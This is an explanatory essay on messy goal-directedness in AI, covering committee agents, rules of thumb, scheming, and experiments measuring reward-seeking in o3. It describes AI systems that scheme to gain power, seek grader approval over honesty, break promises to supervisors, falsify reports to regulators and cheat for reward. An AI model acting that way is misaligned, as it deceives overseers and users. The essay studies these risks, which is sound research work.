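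A trader might try to exploit such a gap by persuading the person to swap the better-paid law job for the music career, and then the music career for the original law job, which is the same job but pays $100 less. Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that follows this policy must remember its past choices, but it never has to decide how law compares with music.

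In 2019 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, described a kind of agent with gaps like this. It is a committee whose members care about different things, and any member can veto a trade. Suppose one member cares about pay and another about free time, and they give three jobs these scores.

| Job | Pay member | Free-time member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

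The committee won't swap job A for B, because the free-time member objects, or B for A, because the pay member objects. Indifference between A and B can't explain these refusals. The committee would gladly swap A for C, so if it were indifferent between A and B, it should also swap B for C. It won't, because the pay member would drop from 8 to 6. No utility function over the three jobs fits this behaviour.

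Still, no trader can pump the committee. To do so, he would have to bring it back to the job it started with, but with less money. If both members prefer more money to less when the job is the same, both would end up worse off than they started. For each member, then, at least one swap must have made that member worse off, and the member would have vetoed it.

The committee does miss good deals, however, and in 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that this gives its members a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. The first raises the pay member's score by 4 and lowers the free-time member's by 1, and the second does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses both. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain

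$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 1.5.$$

After enough agreements of this kind, the committee will behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' scores.

This is a good argument about members who can foresee such offers and keep their promises. The drives in an animal or a neural network may not be able to do either, though a clever agent might make the bargain on their behalf. The agent keeps both values after the bargain, but the bargain still matters for safety, because a member with a veto can block any plan that sacrifices what it cares about, whereas in a sum, a large enough gain for one member outweighs any loss to the other.

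### When rules of thumb win

Another reason a patchwork might last is that thinking takes time and effort. As with Carlsmith's bond trader, good instincts can beat careful reasoning in familiar situations. Suppose that careful planning earns 10 points per decision but costs 2, for a net gain of 8. A rule of thumb costs 0.1 and earns 9 in familiar situations but only 3 in unfamiliar ones. If a share $f$ of situations is unfamiliar, the rule is better on average when

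$$8.9 - 6f > 8, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f < 0.15.$$

Greater ability could change the result of the same sum. If the deduction for planning were only 0.5 points, planning would score a net 9.5 and beat the rule of thumb even in familiar situations. On the other hand, a system with wider experience would find fewer situations unfamiliar, which favours rules of thumb. It could also use both, as people do, by following habits until something surprises it. Having many rules of thumb also doesn't mean having many values, since a trader with many instincts about bonds may want only money.

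### Could a messy mind scheme?

An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Some people expect training to produce schemers because an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to get high scores so that training doesn't change that goal. Carlsmith thinks messy goal-directedness complicates this argument in several ways.

Gradient descent might have more trouble creating a schemer if the mind it is training is messy. In a clean mind, a small change to the goal could improve the score at once, and training would reinforce it. In a messy mind, changing the goal means changing many habits, tastes and patterns of attention together. A slight adjustment to the weights might bring no benefit, so gradient descent would have nothing to reinforce.

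Carlsmith raises a related doubt about whether a schemer would do its tasks as well as an AI that cares about them. He compares two equally able factory-farm workers: Fred, who loves the work, and Bob, who is an animal advocate. An employer who promoted people purely on output would choose Fred. Similarly, training might favour an AI that likes its tasks over one that does them only as a means to power.

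But people often do excellent work for ulterior motives. Carlsmith mentions spies who serve governments they despise, and people who work at hedge funds to give the money away. Bob's job is also especially hard because his compassion conflicts with nearly everything he has to do. An AI that secretly wanted power might feel no comparable conflict while fixing software.

Scheming may also require more organised goals than the work itself does. A chatbot can earn much of its reward with good local habits, such as a polite tone and a sense of which details matter. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that this will lead to power, and it must be ready to stop when behaving well no longer serves that aim. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, an AI that played the strategy game StarCraft. It adapted well enough to win games but was brittle in other ways, and it would have needed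 much better organised goals to play well as part of a long-term plan for power. More general work requires more flexibility than StarCraft, so the gap between the goals needed for work and those needed for scheming may be smaller in future systems.

Carlsmith warns that messy agents can still seek power, and Wentworth's committee helps explain why. Its members disagree about trades that help one at another's expense, but they would all vote for an offer that benefits every member. Gaining money or influence often does. An agent with many conflicting desires may therefore seek power because it would help satisfy each of them, and those desires may conflict only when the agent decides how to use it.

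### Siding with the grader

Carlsmith's discussion of schemers was theoretical, but researchers can now test whether training pushes models towards one broad aim. The most obvious such aim is pleasing the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

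Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This dependence is usually hard to detect, because graders mostly reward what users want. Telling a model that its grader rewards something else doesn't reliably reveal reward-seeking, since a capable model may suspect a test.

The researchers instead changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides, according to which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $f$ is a style, the measure is

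$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader likes it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when users like it}.$$

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users over the grader would have a negative gap. Other pairs of copies replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

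*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results for four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, whichever rival the grader was set against. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the rivals against each other, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

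The most striking result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
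|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

With more training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one if it thought the grader rewarded honesty, so training had not simply made it less honest. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

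The method also passed a check using a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately trained to cheat for reward. On one coding style, the trained version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

But on two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller, and for some rivals the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The student project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the trend may be specific to o3.

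### Why a general habit might spread

Selection can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes how this happens in reinforcement learning. For a trait that can be read off a model's answers, the change in its average level, $T$, after one training step is

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

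Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. If a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%.

In one experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice sums with someone's suggested answer included in the prompt. The researchers rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every suggestion in later tests, where all of them were wrong. Following suggestions was a useful shortcut for a model that was bad at sums, since guessing among four options is right only a quarter of the time. Training reinforced the habit because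 it coincided with reward, not because the model was trying to please a grader.

Whether training favours habits like this or broader strategies may depend on how varied the training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

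Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts in training and reasons about the grader in 1% of them. That gives it 1,000 attempts to get better at pleasing graders, and we can assume that what it learns applies to every task. If the training consists of 10 kinds of task, the model gets about 10,000 attempts at each, so it practices the tricks specific to each task more than it practices pleasing graders. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only about 100 attempts at each, and the general strategy of pleasing graders gets more practice than any task-specific trick.

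*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which the two kinds of strategy compete. Even if an AI rarely reasons about reward at first, enough variety can make that reasoning dominate by the end of training. This can happen only if the reasoning gives the AI an advantage on average and skill at it carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay presents this as a hypothesis to test and describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic.

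A commenter on the essay noted that arithmetic also carries over well but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour anything that works across many tasks, including careful reasoning and perhaps an honest wish to do what people ask. Pleasing the grader has an advantage over honest help only where the grader gives a higher score to a less honest or less helpful response. Better grading would reduce that advantage, but it wouldn't remove reward-seeking that had already developed, because a reward-seeker and a helpful model would then earn the same scores.

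### What becomes of shard theory's prediction

Shard theory predicts that a learner will come to want the things that led to reward, as the baby wants juice, rather than reward itself. The late version of o3 fits this prediction poorly, because on at least some tasks it behaved as if its goal were to satisfy the grader.

The theory's account of learning can explain the exception. Unlike the baby, a language model already has a concept of graders, and it sometimes reasons about them while it works. If that reasoning leads to a high score, credit assignment will strengthen it, and the model may acquire a shard for pleasing graders.

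The hope that such a shard would stay one among many is harder to sustain. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, discusses a related picture, in which training selects among patterns of computation that particular contexts activate. A pattern that helps only with spreadsheets gains influence only when the model works on spreadsheets, whereas one that helps wherever there is a score gains influence nearly everywhere and can prevail over the others in many situations.

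Even so, such a model may have a patchwork of goals. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context, so a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only in work that resembles its training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and tests. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would pursue when nobody is grading it. It might do what it imagines a good grader would reward, try to gain control of the grading, or fall back on whatever other drives its training had left.
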